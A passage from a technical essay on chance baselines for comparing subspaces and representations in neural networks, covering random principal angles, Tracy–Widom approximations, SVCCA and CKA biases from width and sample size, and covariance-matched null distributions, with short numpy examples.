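For equal ranks k, a and b are the same and the lower edge is zero. It is easiest to work with the cosine itself, c = √x. Its density is

$$g(c)=\frac{d}{\pi k}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\sin^2 2a-c^2}}{1-c^2},\qquad 0\le c\le\sin 2a.$$

When k is much smaller than d, sin 2a is close to 2√(k/d), and the denominator 1 − c² is close to 1. What remains is a quarter circle of radius R = 2√(k/d), scaled to have area 1. The usual summaries are then properties of a quarter circle:

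- The largest cosine is about R, or 2√(k/d).
- The mean cosine is 4R/(3π), or about 0.85√(k/d).
- The mean squared cosine is R²/4, or k/d.

The last value agrees with the exact average of the normalised overlap. The quarter circle arises because, for small ranks, the k² entries of $U^\top V$ behave almost like independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, and the singular values of such a matrix follow a quarter circle. Jiang proves the corresponding limits for ranks well below √d, where the largest squared cosine approaches 4k/d, or (√p + √q)²/d for unequal ranks p and q.

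Without the small-rank approximation, the mean cosine is

$$\frac{\sin 2a-2a\cos 2a}{\pi\sin^2 a},$$

with a in radians. The table gives the limiting values for 4,096 dimensions. The mean angles come from integrating the same density.

| Rank k | Largest cosine | Smallest angle | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 82.8° | 0.053 | 0.0039 | 87.0° |
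| 256 | 0.484 | 61.0° | 0.214 | 0.0625 | 77.6° |
| 1,024 | 0.866 | 30.0° | 0.436 | 0.25 | 63.0° |
| 2,048 | 1 | 0° | 0.637 | 0.5 | 45.0° |

The approximation 2√(k/d) gives 0.125 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 256, where the correct edge is 0.484. At rank 1,024 it gives 1 instead of 0.866, which is too inaccurate to use. The approximation for the mean cosine is still within 3% at rank 1,024.

At rank 2,048, the subspaces have half the dimension of the full space. Changing variables from x to θ then gives a constant density of 2/π, so the principal angles are spread uniformly between 0° and 90°. Aubrun calls this fact remarkable and could not find it in earlier literature. The angle between two random lines in a plane, which are also subspaces of half the dimension, is uniformly distributed too.

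### Why the largest angle says so little

The largest angle between two random subspaces A and B of equal rank k is almost exactly 90°. A unit vector in A has k − 1 free parameters, and it is perpendicular to all of B if its inner products with B's k basis vectors are all zero. We can therefore make all but one of these inner products zero, and we can usually make the last one very small.

Absil and colleagues give the exact distribution of the largest angle. The probability that it is smaller than θ is a constant, times $(\sin\theta)^{k(d-k)}$, times a hypergeometric function that increases with θ. At θ = 90° the whole expression equals 1, so for smaller θ

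$$P(\theta_k<\theta)\le(\sin\theta)^{k(d-k)}.$$

At rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions, the exponent is 65,280. The sine of 89° is 0.99985, and raising it to this power gives about 0.00005. So fewer than one random pair in 20,000 has all of its principal angles below 89°. The median of the largest angle is about 89.9°.

We would thus expect a largest angle near 90° from unrelated subspaces, but closely related ones can produce it too. If two rank-16 subspaces share 15 directions and their remaining directions are perpendicular, the largest angle is 90° even though the normalised overlap is 0.94. The same problem affects the distance $\|P_A-P_B\|_2$, which Absil and colleagues describe as arguably the most important distance between subspaces in engineering. It equals the sine of the largest angle, so it is 1 for this pair and almost 1 for random pairs.

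Even a largest angle of 85° at rank 16 would be overwhelming evidence against the two subspaces being uniformly random and independent, because every direction in A would then be within 85° of B.

If q is larger than p, there are q conditions but only p − 1 free parameters, so the largest angle stays near 90° − (b − a). This is why none of the sixteen angles in the earlier example with ranks 16 and 1,024 came close to 90°. *Beyond singular value gaps in randomized subspace approximation* (Wang and Townsend, 2026) extends the exact formula of Absil and colleagues to unequal ranks, and to random subspaces that are more likely to lie near some directions than others. For a subspace of rank 7 and a random one of rank 14 in 100 dimensions, the paper's program computed the whole distribution in less than a second.

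### The distribution of the largest cosine

Researchers often report the first principal angle, which is more informative than the last. To test an observed value, we need to know how the largest cosine varies around the edge of the limiting density. Exact algorithms exist, but they work poorly in large dimensions. *A Tracy-Widom Empirical Estimator For Valid P-values With High-Dimensional Datasets* (2018) notes that a 2016 algorithm becomes unstable and overflows numerically as the parameters increase.

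Johnstone's 2008 paper provides an approximation that needs only a few lines of arithmetic. It uses the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalue of a large random symmetric matrix and turns up in many other problems of this kind. The distribution has no parameters, so a few percentiles are enough for most purposes. In our notation, slightly adjust the two angles,

$$\sin^2 a'=\frac{p-\frac12}{d-1},\qquad \sin^2 b'=\frac{q-\frac12}{d-1},$$

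and compute

$$\mu=2\log\tan(a'+b'),\qquad \sigma^3=\frac{16}{(d-1)^2\,\sin^2(2a'+2b')\,\sin 2a'\,\sin 2b'}.$$

Then, for the largest squared cosine $x_1$,

$$\log\frac{x_1}{1-x_1}\approx\mu+\sigma Z,$$

where Z follows the Tracy–Widom distribution for real matrices. Its median is −1.27, its 95th percentile is 0.98 and its 99th is 2.02. In Python, the 95th percentile of the largest cosine is:

```
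a = np.arcsin(np.sqrt((p - 0.5) / (d - 1)))
b = np.arcsin(np.sqrt((q - 0.5) / (d - 1)))
mu = 2 * np.log(np.tan(a + b))
sigma = (16 / ((d - 1)**2 * np.sin(2*a + 2*b)**2
         * np.sin(2*a) * np.sin(2*b)))**(1/3)
cos95 = np.sqrt(1 / (1 + np.exp(-(mu + 0.9793 * sigma))))
```

For p = q = 16 and d = 4,096, μ is −4.179 and σ is 0.102. At the median, the logarithm is −4.179 − 1.27 × 0.102 = −4.309, which gives a squared cosine of 0.0133 and a cosine of 0.115. At the 95th percentile, the logarithm is −4.079 and the cosine is 0.129. The next table gives the results for other ranks.

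| Rank k | Limiting edge | Median largest cosine | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.129 | 0.136 |
| 64 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.252 | 0.257 |
| 256 | 0.484 | 0.480 | 0.487 | 0.490 |
| 1,024 | 0.866 | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.869 |

The largest cosine is usually below the edge, by about 8% at rank 16 and by much less at higher ranks. It also varies less as the rank grows. At rank 1,024 it is typically 0.864, and a value of 0.88 would be well outside the chance range.

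There is no entry for rank 2,048 because the approximation requires the edge to be below 1, so that the largest cosine can fall on either side of it. At rank 2,048, which is half the full dimension, p + q equals d, so the edge is exactly 1 and the largest cosine falls just below it. The smallest angle is then typically a few hundredths of a degree.

The theorem assumes that the ranks are a fixed fraction of d, and rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions is a very small fraction. But Jiang also proves a Tracy–Widom limit for ranks well below √d. Johnstone's proof covers only even p, though his simulations suggest that odd p works equally well.

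The more practical limit is accuracy at very small ranks. Johnstone (2009), in *Approximate null distribution of the largest root in multivariate analysis*, compared the approximation with exact tables. For p = 2, the approximate 95th percentile of the squared cosine was within 5% of the exact value in most cases and within 10% in the rest. The larger errors occurred when the ranks were similar and the space was much larger than both, as is usual for concept subspaces. For two planes in 4,096 dimensions, I calculated the 95th percentile of the largest cosine directly and got 0.046, while the approximation gives 0.048. The error in the squared cosine is about 12%, slightly more than Johnstone found. This error is conservative, because a threshold that is too high makes false alarms rarer. For p = 1 there is only one angle, and the Beta distribution gives exact percentiles.

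A far larger error comes from treating the best-aligned direction as if we had chosen it in advance, when it is found by searching all directions of A. A fixed direction has an average squared cosine of 16/4,096, or 0.0039, with a random subspace of rank 16. The probability of a squared cosine of 0.0133 or more is about 4 in a million under the corresponding Beta distribution. But 0.0133 is the median for the largest squared cosine between two random subspaces of rank 16, so half of all unrelated pairs would look at least this significant if we treated their best-aligned direction as fixed.

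Standard statistical software makes the same mistake. In Johnstone's example of apple trees grown on six different rootstocks, with four measurements per tree, the default method in common packages gives a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest root, which plays the same role as our largest squared cosine. The correct value is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the Tracy–Widom approximation gives 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. The default leads to the same conclusion as the correct value here, but it gets steadily worse as the number of dimensions to search grows. In Johnstone's comparison, it was off by a factor of at least four for two variables and about a thousand for six.

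### How far from zero each summary lies by chance

For random subspaces of rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically 0.115, about thirty times the mean squared cosine of 0.0039. If a paper reported the largest cosine without a baseline, it would look like a modest relationship, even though the mean angle between the same subspaces, 87°, suggests independence.

The summaries also grow at different rates. For small ranks, quadrupling k doubles the chance value of the largest and the mean cosine, but it quadruples the mean squared cosine. The mean angle moves away from 90° at the same rate as the mean cosine grows:

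$$\text{mean angle}\approx 90^\circ-48.6^\circ\sqrt{k/d}.$$

A summary whose chance value is far from zero can be as good as one whose chance value is near zero, as long as we compare it with the right baseline. The kind of relationship it detects matters more. Suppose two rank-16 subspaces share one direction exactly and are otherwise random.

| Summary | Unrelated | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|
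| Largest cosine | 0.115 | 1 |
| Mean cosine | 0.053 | 0.111 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.0039 | 0.066 |
| Mean angle | 87.0° | 81.6° |
| Largest angle | 89.9° | 89.9° |

The largest cosine shows the shared direction most clearly, but it does not measure the other fifteen. The mean squared cosine rises about 17-fold, because squaring gives the large cosine more weight, while the mean cosine only doubles. The mean angle falls by 5.4°, many times its chance variation, but a reader could easily take the resulting 81.6° to mean that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. The shared direction does not change the largest angle.

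If many cosines were slightly raised instead, the averages would be the better choice. They vary very little by chance, so many small increases together can be detectable, even though the largest cosine may stay within its usual range.

All of these summaries come from the same singular values, so a simulation can produce their null distributions together. With orthonormal bases `U` and `V` of two random subspaces:

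```
c = np.linalg.svd(U.T @ V, compute_uv=False).clip(0, 1)
c.max(), c.mean(), (c**2).mean(), np.degrees(np.arccos(c)).mean()
```

The formula for the mean angle can also be used to check published baselines. Park and colleagues report 88.7°, which matches the formula for rank 3 in about 4,000 dimensions or rank 4 in about 5,000, both reasonable for probes with four answer options. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports 79.1° for rank 10, but the formula gives 87.6° in 4,096 dimensions and 79.1° only in about 200. Uniformly random subspaces of a large language model's full activation space would not produce this baseline, so the study presumably drew its random pairs from a smaller space or in some other way. The choice matters because a mean angle of 79° in 4,096 dimensions would be strong evidence of shared directions.

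## What changes when canonical correlations are computed across examples?

The measurements so far compared subspaces of activation space, so chance overlap depended on the width d. Researchers who compare whole layers or models usually compute the same cosines in a space with one dimension per example. The same formulas apply, with the number of examples n in place of d. Since n is often not much larger than the ranks, chance values can be very high.

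### One matrix, two spaces

Suppose we run n examples through a model and store one layer's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each example and a column for each of the d neurons (here, a neuron is any coordinate of the activation). Each row is a point in d-dimensional activation space, and each column is a vector of one neuron's responses to the n examples. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) treat each neuron as its column and a layer as the subspace that its columns span.

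The canonical correlations between two layers are the cosines of the principal angles between these subspaces. Once we subtract each column's mean, the cosine between two columns is their ordinary correlation across examples. The first canonical correlation is therefore the highest correlation that a weighted sum of one layer's neurons can have with a weighted sum of the other's. The two layers can have different widths and belong to different models, as long as they process the same examples.

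A singular value decomposition of X gives bases in both spaces. The right singular vectors have d entries and are the principal components, or directions in activation space. The left singular vectors have n entries and span the layer's subspace in the space of examples. For the top ten principal components of two datasets at a layer of width 4,096, the chance normalised overlap is 10/4,096, or 0.0024. For the top ten left singular vectors of two layers over 1,000 examples, it is 10/999, or 0.010. The denominator is 999 because centring makes every column perpendicular to the vector of ones, which leaves n − 1 dimensions.

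### The null result for Gaussian data

Bykhovskaya and Gorin state the result for two independent sets of p and q variables. The n examples are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution with mean zero. If p + q ≤ n, the squared canonical correlations follow the Jacobi ensemble, with n in place of d.

The variables within each set may have any covariance matrix, provided none of them is a linear combination of the others. We can replace the variables with uncorrelated mixtures of equal variance without changing the subspace they span. The columns are then independent standard Gaussian vectors, so they span a uniformly random subspace. As in activation space, only one of the two subspaces has to be random, so the other set can have any distribution.

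In practice, the most important assumption is that the examples are independent. Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that this can be relaxed slightly, to uncorrelated examples under some technical conditions, but not dropped. Tokens from the same document probably violate it. In an extreme case, 1,000 examples might consist of 500 prompts that each appear twice. Every column then has matching pairs of entries and lies in a 500-dimensional subspace, so the correct dimension is 500.

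### When unrelated layers correlate perfectly

For two unrelated sets of 400 components measured on 1,000 examples, the true canonical correlations are all zero. But the squared sample correlations average 400/1,000, or 0.4, and the largest is close to 0.96, the edge of the limiting distribution from the previous section. The unsquared correlations average 0.56, and the largest is about 0.98.

With 600 components on each side, p + q exceeds n by 200, so 200 correlations are exactly 1. Centring removes a dimension and raises the count to 201. The mean squared correlation is 0.6. The other 400 correlations behave like those in the first example, because they equal the correlations between the orthogonal complements, which have rank 400.

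The next table applies the same formulas to two unrelated layers of width 4,096, assuming that both have full rank and ignoring centring.

| Examples | Correlations forced to 1 | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6,144 | 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | about 1 |
| 40,960 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
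| 409,600 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Even with ten examples per neuron, some weighted sum of one layer's neurons has a correlation of about 0.6 with a weighted sum of the other's.

The first row is an instance of a theorem in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019). The theorem covers every similarity measure that stays the same when we mix a layer's neurons by an invertible matrix. If two layers of the same width both have rank n, the columns of each span the entire space of examples, so an invertible matrix turns one layer into the other. The measure must then give both layers the same similarity to any third layer, whatever they have learned.

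### What this does to SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues' method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), first keeps enough singular vectors of each layer to explain 99% of its variance, then averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced subspaces. They introduced the first step because many low-variance directions are mostly noise, but it also lowers the chance level by reducing the ranks.

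The number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance differs between layers and changes during training, so the chance level does too. Over 10,000 independent examples, two unrelated subspaces have a mean correlation of 0.04 if both have rank 25, and 0.17 if both have rank 400. Chance values of this size can't explain the nearly perfect similarity that Raghu and colleagues found between batch normalisation layers and the layers just before them, but they could affect a ranking of layers or training stages with low scores.

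For convolutional networks, the dimension also depends on how we arrange the data. When Raghu and colleagues compare two versions of the same layer, they treat each grid position as another example. With 10,000 images, a layer with 64 channels on a 16 × 16 grid would then give 64 columns of 2.56 million entries each. The chance normalised overlap would be 0.000025, though the true level is probably higher because neighbouring positions aren't independent. When they compare different layers, they treat each position in each channel as a separate neuron, so the same activations form 16,384 columns of only 10,000 entries. Without the truncation step, two such layers would have perfect canonical correlations even if they were unrelated.

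*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) instead keeps ten components per layer and averages the squared correlations. The chance level is then 10/(n − 1) for every pair of layers, but ten components may leave out much of what a layer represents.

### Why wider models look more similar

Kornblith and colleagues also objected that canonical correlations ignore how much a layer varies along each direction, even though networks trained from different random initialisations have similar high-variance components. They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives more weight to these components. For centred activations X and Y, its linear version is

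$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Mixing the neurons can change this score, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But its chance level is still above zero and rises with width, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Suppose two layers of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$ are independent, and all neurons are uncorrelated with variance 1. The true covariance between any neuron in one layer and any neuron in the other is zero, but its estimate from n examples has a mean square of 1/(n − 1). There are $d_xd_y$ such pairs, so the squared estimates add up to

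$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

on average. This is the same count of pairs that gave pq/d for random subspaces. After the normalisation in CKA, the chance level is of order d/n.

For Gaussian data and equal widths, averaging the numerator and denominator separately gives a more precise estimate of chance CKA, about d/(n + d). This is 0.09 with ten times as many examples as neurons, 0.5 with equal numbers, and 0.89 with eight times as many neurons as examples. If some directions have much more variance than others, d becomes the effective dimension, which is smaller than the width and equals the squared trace of the covariance matrix divided by the trace of its square.

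Real similarity doesn't remove the effect. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers share a signal and the number of examples is fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value s. In their Gaussian model, the same averaging gives a measured value of about

$$\frac{s+d/n}{1+d/n}.$$

A true CKA of 0.25 would thus come out as about 0.63 when d = n and 0.92 when d = 8n. The chance correction from the section on average overlap, with d/(n + d) as the chance level, recovers s = 0.25 in both cases.

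Murphy and Zylberberg (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found the same problem in brain recordings, which usually have many more features than samples. Shuffling the data to break the link between stimuli and responses did not drastically change the standard CKA score. They recommend a debiased version, which uses unbiased estimates of the numerator and of the quantities in the denominator. The ratio can still be slightly biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA is exactly unbiased, and they propose a related distance that has an unbiased estimator.

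For unrelated layers of width d compared across n examples, the mean squared canonical correlation is d/(n − 1) until it reaches 1, while the mean correlation grows roughly with the square root of d/n. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the mean correlation peaks near d = n and then falls in proportion to n/d. It probably falls because the sum of the correlations is divided by d, although at most n − 1 of them can be nonzero. Those n − 1 correlations all equal 1, so the mean is (n − 1)/d.

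### Which claims of convergence weakened

The width effect matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even between vision and language models. More capable models are usually wider, so a higher chance level alone could make their representations look more alike.

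Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The ratio of width to number of examples ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers and calibrated it against scores from shuffled data. They then correlated the scores with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
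|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (smaller set of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure finds each example's ten nearest neighbours in both models and computes the fraction that the two sets share. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of width, and calibration hardly changed its trend.

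All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and shared neighbours. But the evidence that similarity in overall geometry increases with capability became weaker. Gröger and colleagues say that this trend disappears, which seems too strong for linear CKA, where the correlation is still 0.45. The precision of that figure is hard to judge because the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models.

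Width is probably not the only cause either. Debiased CKA has almost no width effect on average, yet it also lost its trend. The search over layers is a likely reason, because deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. Gröger and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the width effect. They compared vision models within two families on the same 1,024 images, and the CKA value needed to exceed chance rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

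Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on global geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. For each model, they built the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the examples, and counted the links that two models share. After the same calibration, this measure also rose with capability. The trend weakened when the shared links also had to match in length. They argue that models converge on which examples are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

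I find the evidence about distances more convincing than the evidence about global structure. The minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each example to its nearest neighbour, so these links make up more than half of the tree. It is not surprising, then, that the tree measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with shared neighbours.

### Which dimension belongs in the formula?

The dimension in the chance formula is the length of the vectors whose inner products we take. In code, it is the number of rows of `U` and `V` in `U.T @ V`. This is d if each row stands for a neuron and n if each row stands for an example (n − 1 after centring).

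| Comparison | What each row stands for | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of two probes at the same layer | a neuron | d |
| Principal components of two datasets at the same layer | a neuron | d |
| Responses of two layers to the same prompts | an example | n − 1 |
| SVCCA between two models | an example | n − 1 |

When probe weights are compared, more examples usually make the weights more accurate but don't change the chance level for a given rank and width. In a comparison across examples, the formula doesn't include layer width, but a wider layer can have a higher rank, which raises the chance level.

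Chance overlap is higher when two probes are trained on the same examples and there are fewer examples than neurons in the layer. With a standard penalty on the size of the weights, each weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations. If we train two probes on the same 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, both sets of weights lie in the same subspace of at most 500 dimensions. For rank 3, the chance normalised overlap is then at least about 3/500, or 0.006, instead of 3/4,096, or 0.0007.

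## When is a uniformly random subspace too weak a comparison?

A uniformly random subspace is too weak a comparison when the method that finds the concept subspaces favours some directions of activation space over others. Many methods do, because they estimate a subspace from activations, which vary far more along some directions than others. Two subspaces from the same layer can then overlap in the high-variance directions, whatever concepts the researcher was looking for.

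### Why unrelated concepts lean the same way

A common way to find a concept direction is to average the activations for 100 prompts that contain the concept and for 100 that don't, then subtract one average from the other. Suppose the concept has no effect on this layer. The difference still won't be zero, because the averages come from different prompts. If the activations have covariance matrix Σ, each average has covariance Σ/100 and their difference has covariance Σ/50. The difference has a random direction, but it tends to point where the activations vary most. A second concept with no effect, tested on 200 other prompts, gives a random direction with the same tendency.

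Principal component analysis favours high-variance directions even more strongly, because it selects the directions with the most variance. A linear probe fitted by least squares favours low-variance directions instead. If the labels are unrelated to the activations and there are many examples, the probe's weights have covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$. Along directions where activations barely vary, even a large weight hardly changes the predictions, so the data determine that weight poorly and most of the noise ends up there. A penalty on large weights counteracts this. The right comparison therefore depends on how the researcher found the subspaces.

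### Effective dimension

Draw two independent vectors x and y with mean zero and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$. Averaging first over y and then over x gives

$$E\big[(x^\top y)^2\big]=E\big[x^\top\Sigma_2\,x\big]=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2).$$

The average squared lengths of the vectors are $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2$. If the lengths don't vary much, we can divide by these averages to get the expected squared cosine:

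$$E[\cos^2\theta]\approx\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2}.$$

When both vectors have the same covariance Σ, the right-hand side is one divided by

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. This is the effective dimension, which also took the place of the width in the chance level of CKA. Neuroscientists call it the participation ratio, as in *Multi-area activity in mouse motor cortex*. If m directions have equal variance and the others have none, the effective dimension is m.

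Two subspaces of rank k, each spanned by k such vectors, again form k² pairs. Dividing the pairs' total overlap by k gives a chance normalised overlap of about $k/d_{\text{eff}}$, as long as k is much smaller than the effective dimension.

Suppose, for example, that the variance along the ith principal component is proportional to 1/i, in 4,096 dimensions. The variances add up to 8.895 and their squares to 1.645, so the effective dimension is 8.895²/1.645, or about 48. At rank 4, the chance overlap is about 4/48, or 0.083, compared with 0.001 for uniformly random subspaces.

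The spectrum is only an illustration. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports eigenvalues that fall roughly as 1/i between ranks 2 and 80, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But those eigenvalues describe how strongly each direction affects the next-token probabilities, not activation variance, which could fall faster or more slowly.

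### Where the simple formula fails

At rank 64, the formula gives a chance overlap of 1.33, which is impossible. The formula assumes that a random subspace contains each principal component in proportion to the component's variance. At this rank, the subspace would have to contain the first component more than seven times over.

We can fix this by looking at the average projector again. For two independent random subspaces with the same distribution, the average total overlap is exactly $\operatorname{tr}(E[P_A]^2)$. Let $s_i$ be the average share of the ith principal component's squared length that lies in the subspace. Flipping the sign of any component doesn't change the distribution, so the average projector has the $s_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere in the basis of principal components. A good approximation is

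$$s_i\approx\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+c},\qquad\text{with } c \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i s_i=k,$$

and the chance normalised overlap is then $\frac1k\sum_i s_i^2$. The share is proportional to the variance for weak components and levels off at 1 for strong ones. (Picozzi uses the same sum, with a fixed constant in place of c, as a soft count of directions. Picozzi's "effective dimension" is this count, so it isn't comparable with ours.)

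For the 1/i spectrum in 4,096 dimensions, the three chance levels are as follows.

| Rank k | Uniform, k/d | k divided by effective dimension | With levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.083 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.0156 | 1.33 | 0.16 |

The last column is still an approximation, slightly too high at the lowest ranks. At rank 4 it gives 0.083 instead of 0.055, but even 0.055 is more than 50 times the uniform level. The standard deviation at rank 4 also rises, from 0.0003 for uniform subspaces to a few hundredths for subspaces that follow the variance of the activations. An overlap of 0.08 would therefore be ordinary for the second kind, even though it is more than 200 standard deviations above the uniform average.

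The earlier overlap of 0.02 between two rank-64 subspaces was 13 standard deviations above chance when compared with uniformly random subspaces, which could be evidence of shared directions. If differences of averages span the subspaces and the variances fall as 1/i, the chance level is about 0.16. An overlap of 0.02 is far below that, which could mean that something keeps the concepts apart. If the subspaces instead come from least-squares probes, the relevant variances are those of $\Sigma^{-1}$, which are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 4,096. Their effective dimension is 3,072, so the chance level is 64/3,072, or 0.021, and an overlap of 0.02 could be no evidence of either.

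### When one direction holds almost all the variance

The simple formula fails even at low rank if a single direction dominates. If one direction holds 97% of the variance, the effective dimension is at most 1/0.97², or 1.06, and the formula gives a rank-4 overlap of nearly 4. Most draws point close to the dominant direction, so the span of four draws nearly contains it. The draws differ in their small components along other directions, which determine the other three dimensions of the span.

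Two such subspaces share about one dimension out of four, so their overlap is about 0.25 plus the contribution of the other three. If the remaining variance is spread evenly over 4,095 directions, those three dimensions contribute almost nothing. If the remaining variance falls as 1/i, the total overlap is about 0.28. For other small ranks k above 1, the floor is about 1/k. At rank 1, the average overlap is about 0.65 instead of 1, because a single draw sometimes contains little of the dominant direction.

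This situation is common in language models. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers. In some models, this depends on the first token position. Excluding that position from each text lowered the top direction's share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%, which raised the effective dimension from about 1 to at least 33. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%. A researcher who computes the covariance over all positions but takes concept directions only from the last token of each prompt could therefore get a badly wrong chance level.

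If the dominant direction isn't of interest, we can remove it from the activations before estimating the subspaces. The random subspaces then have to come from the same reduced activations.

### How to draw covariance-matched subspaces

Simulating the chance level is usually easier than calculating it, and neuroscientists have done so for about a decade. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) studied reaching movements in two monkeys in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other while the animals prepared and then made a reach, and took the top ten principal components of the activity in each phase. The movement components captured very little of the variance in preparatory activity, relative to the most that any ten dimensions could capture.

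The low overlap between the two phases could have been due to chance, since random subspaces of a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. To check, Elsayed and colleagues estimated the covariance of the neurons over the whole task, drew 10,000 random subspaces according to it, and recomputed their alignment index each time. The real index was lower than the random ones in both monkeys (P < 0.001), so the two phases overlapped less than we would expect from the uneven spread of activity across directions.

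The same procedure for a language model takes five steps:

1. Collect activations for both concepts, from the layer and token positions used to find the subspaces, and subtract their mean.
2. Form p weighted sums of these activations, with independent standard Gaussian weights. Each sum is a random vector with the covariance of the activations, apart from a scale factor.
3. Orthonormalise the p vectors to get a random subspace of rank p.
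4. Do the same with new weights for rank q, and compute the overlap exactly as for the real pair.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more.

In Python, with one row of `X` per example:

```
Xc = X - X.mean(axis=0)
def draw(k):
    return np.linalg.qr(Xc.T @ np.random.randn(len(Xc), k))[0]
null = [np.sum((draw(p).T @ draw(q))**2) / min(p, q)
        for _ in range(1000)]
```

Estimating the variance from a sample makes it look more uneven than it is. With $n$ examples, the estimated effective dimension is roughly $1/(1/d_{\text{eff}}+1/n)$. With 1,000 examples, a true value of 48 comes out as 46, but 4,096 comes out as about 800. Chance levels from small samples are therefore too high, especially when the true variance is spread over many directions.

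Reducing the data to its top principal components also raises the chance level. If we keep the top 20 components of the 1/i spectrum, the effective dimension falls from 48 to 8. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, a study of decision-making in monkeys, skipped this step in its main analysis because its random vectors would have covered only a small part of the space of possible representations, which would have distorted the estimated probability of finding a given one by chance. But if the estimator works on the reduced data, its directions all lie in the reduced space, so we should draw the random subspaces from that space too.

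The choice of covariance matrix also affects what the test can detect. Elsayed and colleagues used one matrix for the whole task. Suppose we instead drew one subspace from the covariance of preparatory activity and the other from that of movement activity. If the two kinds of activity lay in perpendicular subspaces, each pair of random draws would be perpendicular too, and the real overlap would look like chance because the baseline would already include the separation the study was looking for. In our formula, this is the case where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)$ is zero. Separate matrices are useful for the narrower question of whether two concept subspaces align more than the general activity in their two conditions does.

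*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses the pooled approach, drawing 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces from the combined covariance of two conditions. The p-value is the fraction of random subspaces with a lower index than the real one, so the test can only detect unusually low overlap. The paper's term for the result is "shuffled baseline", but the procedure doesn't shuffle anything. Shuffling the concept labels is a different method and can give a different answer.

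### An overlap near 1 in post-training

Jha and colleagues recently used a uniform baseline to compare subspaces in a language model. They found that the subspaces for correct and incorrect answers to the same prompts almost coincide in the small group of coordinates with large average activations. They derived the chance overlap for uniformly random subspaces, which is close to zero when the rank is small, and concluded that an overlap near 1 reflects "mathematically profound shared structure" between correct and incorrect answers.

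The subspaces share nearly all their directions, but comparing them with the uniform baseline only rules out random orientations, which we wouldn't expect from one model answering the same prompts twice. The choice of coordinates also makes agreement likely, because the selection rule picks those whose average activation is far from zero. If the activations weren't centred first, this average would be a dominant direction in both subspaces. The overlap would then be high for almost any two sets of answers, whether or not they differed in correctness.

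Covariance-matched subspaces would also be too weak a comparison. Jha and colleagues obtained their subspaces by spectral decomposition, which picks the strongest directions, while a covariance-matched draw only tends towards them. With the 1/i spectrum, two covariance-matched subspaces of rank 4 overlap by about 0.055, but the top four principal components of two large samples from the same distribution have an overlap close to 1. We should therefore expect principal components to overlap well above the covariance-matched level, even if the two samples differ only by chance.

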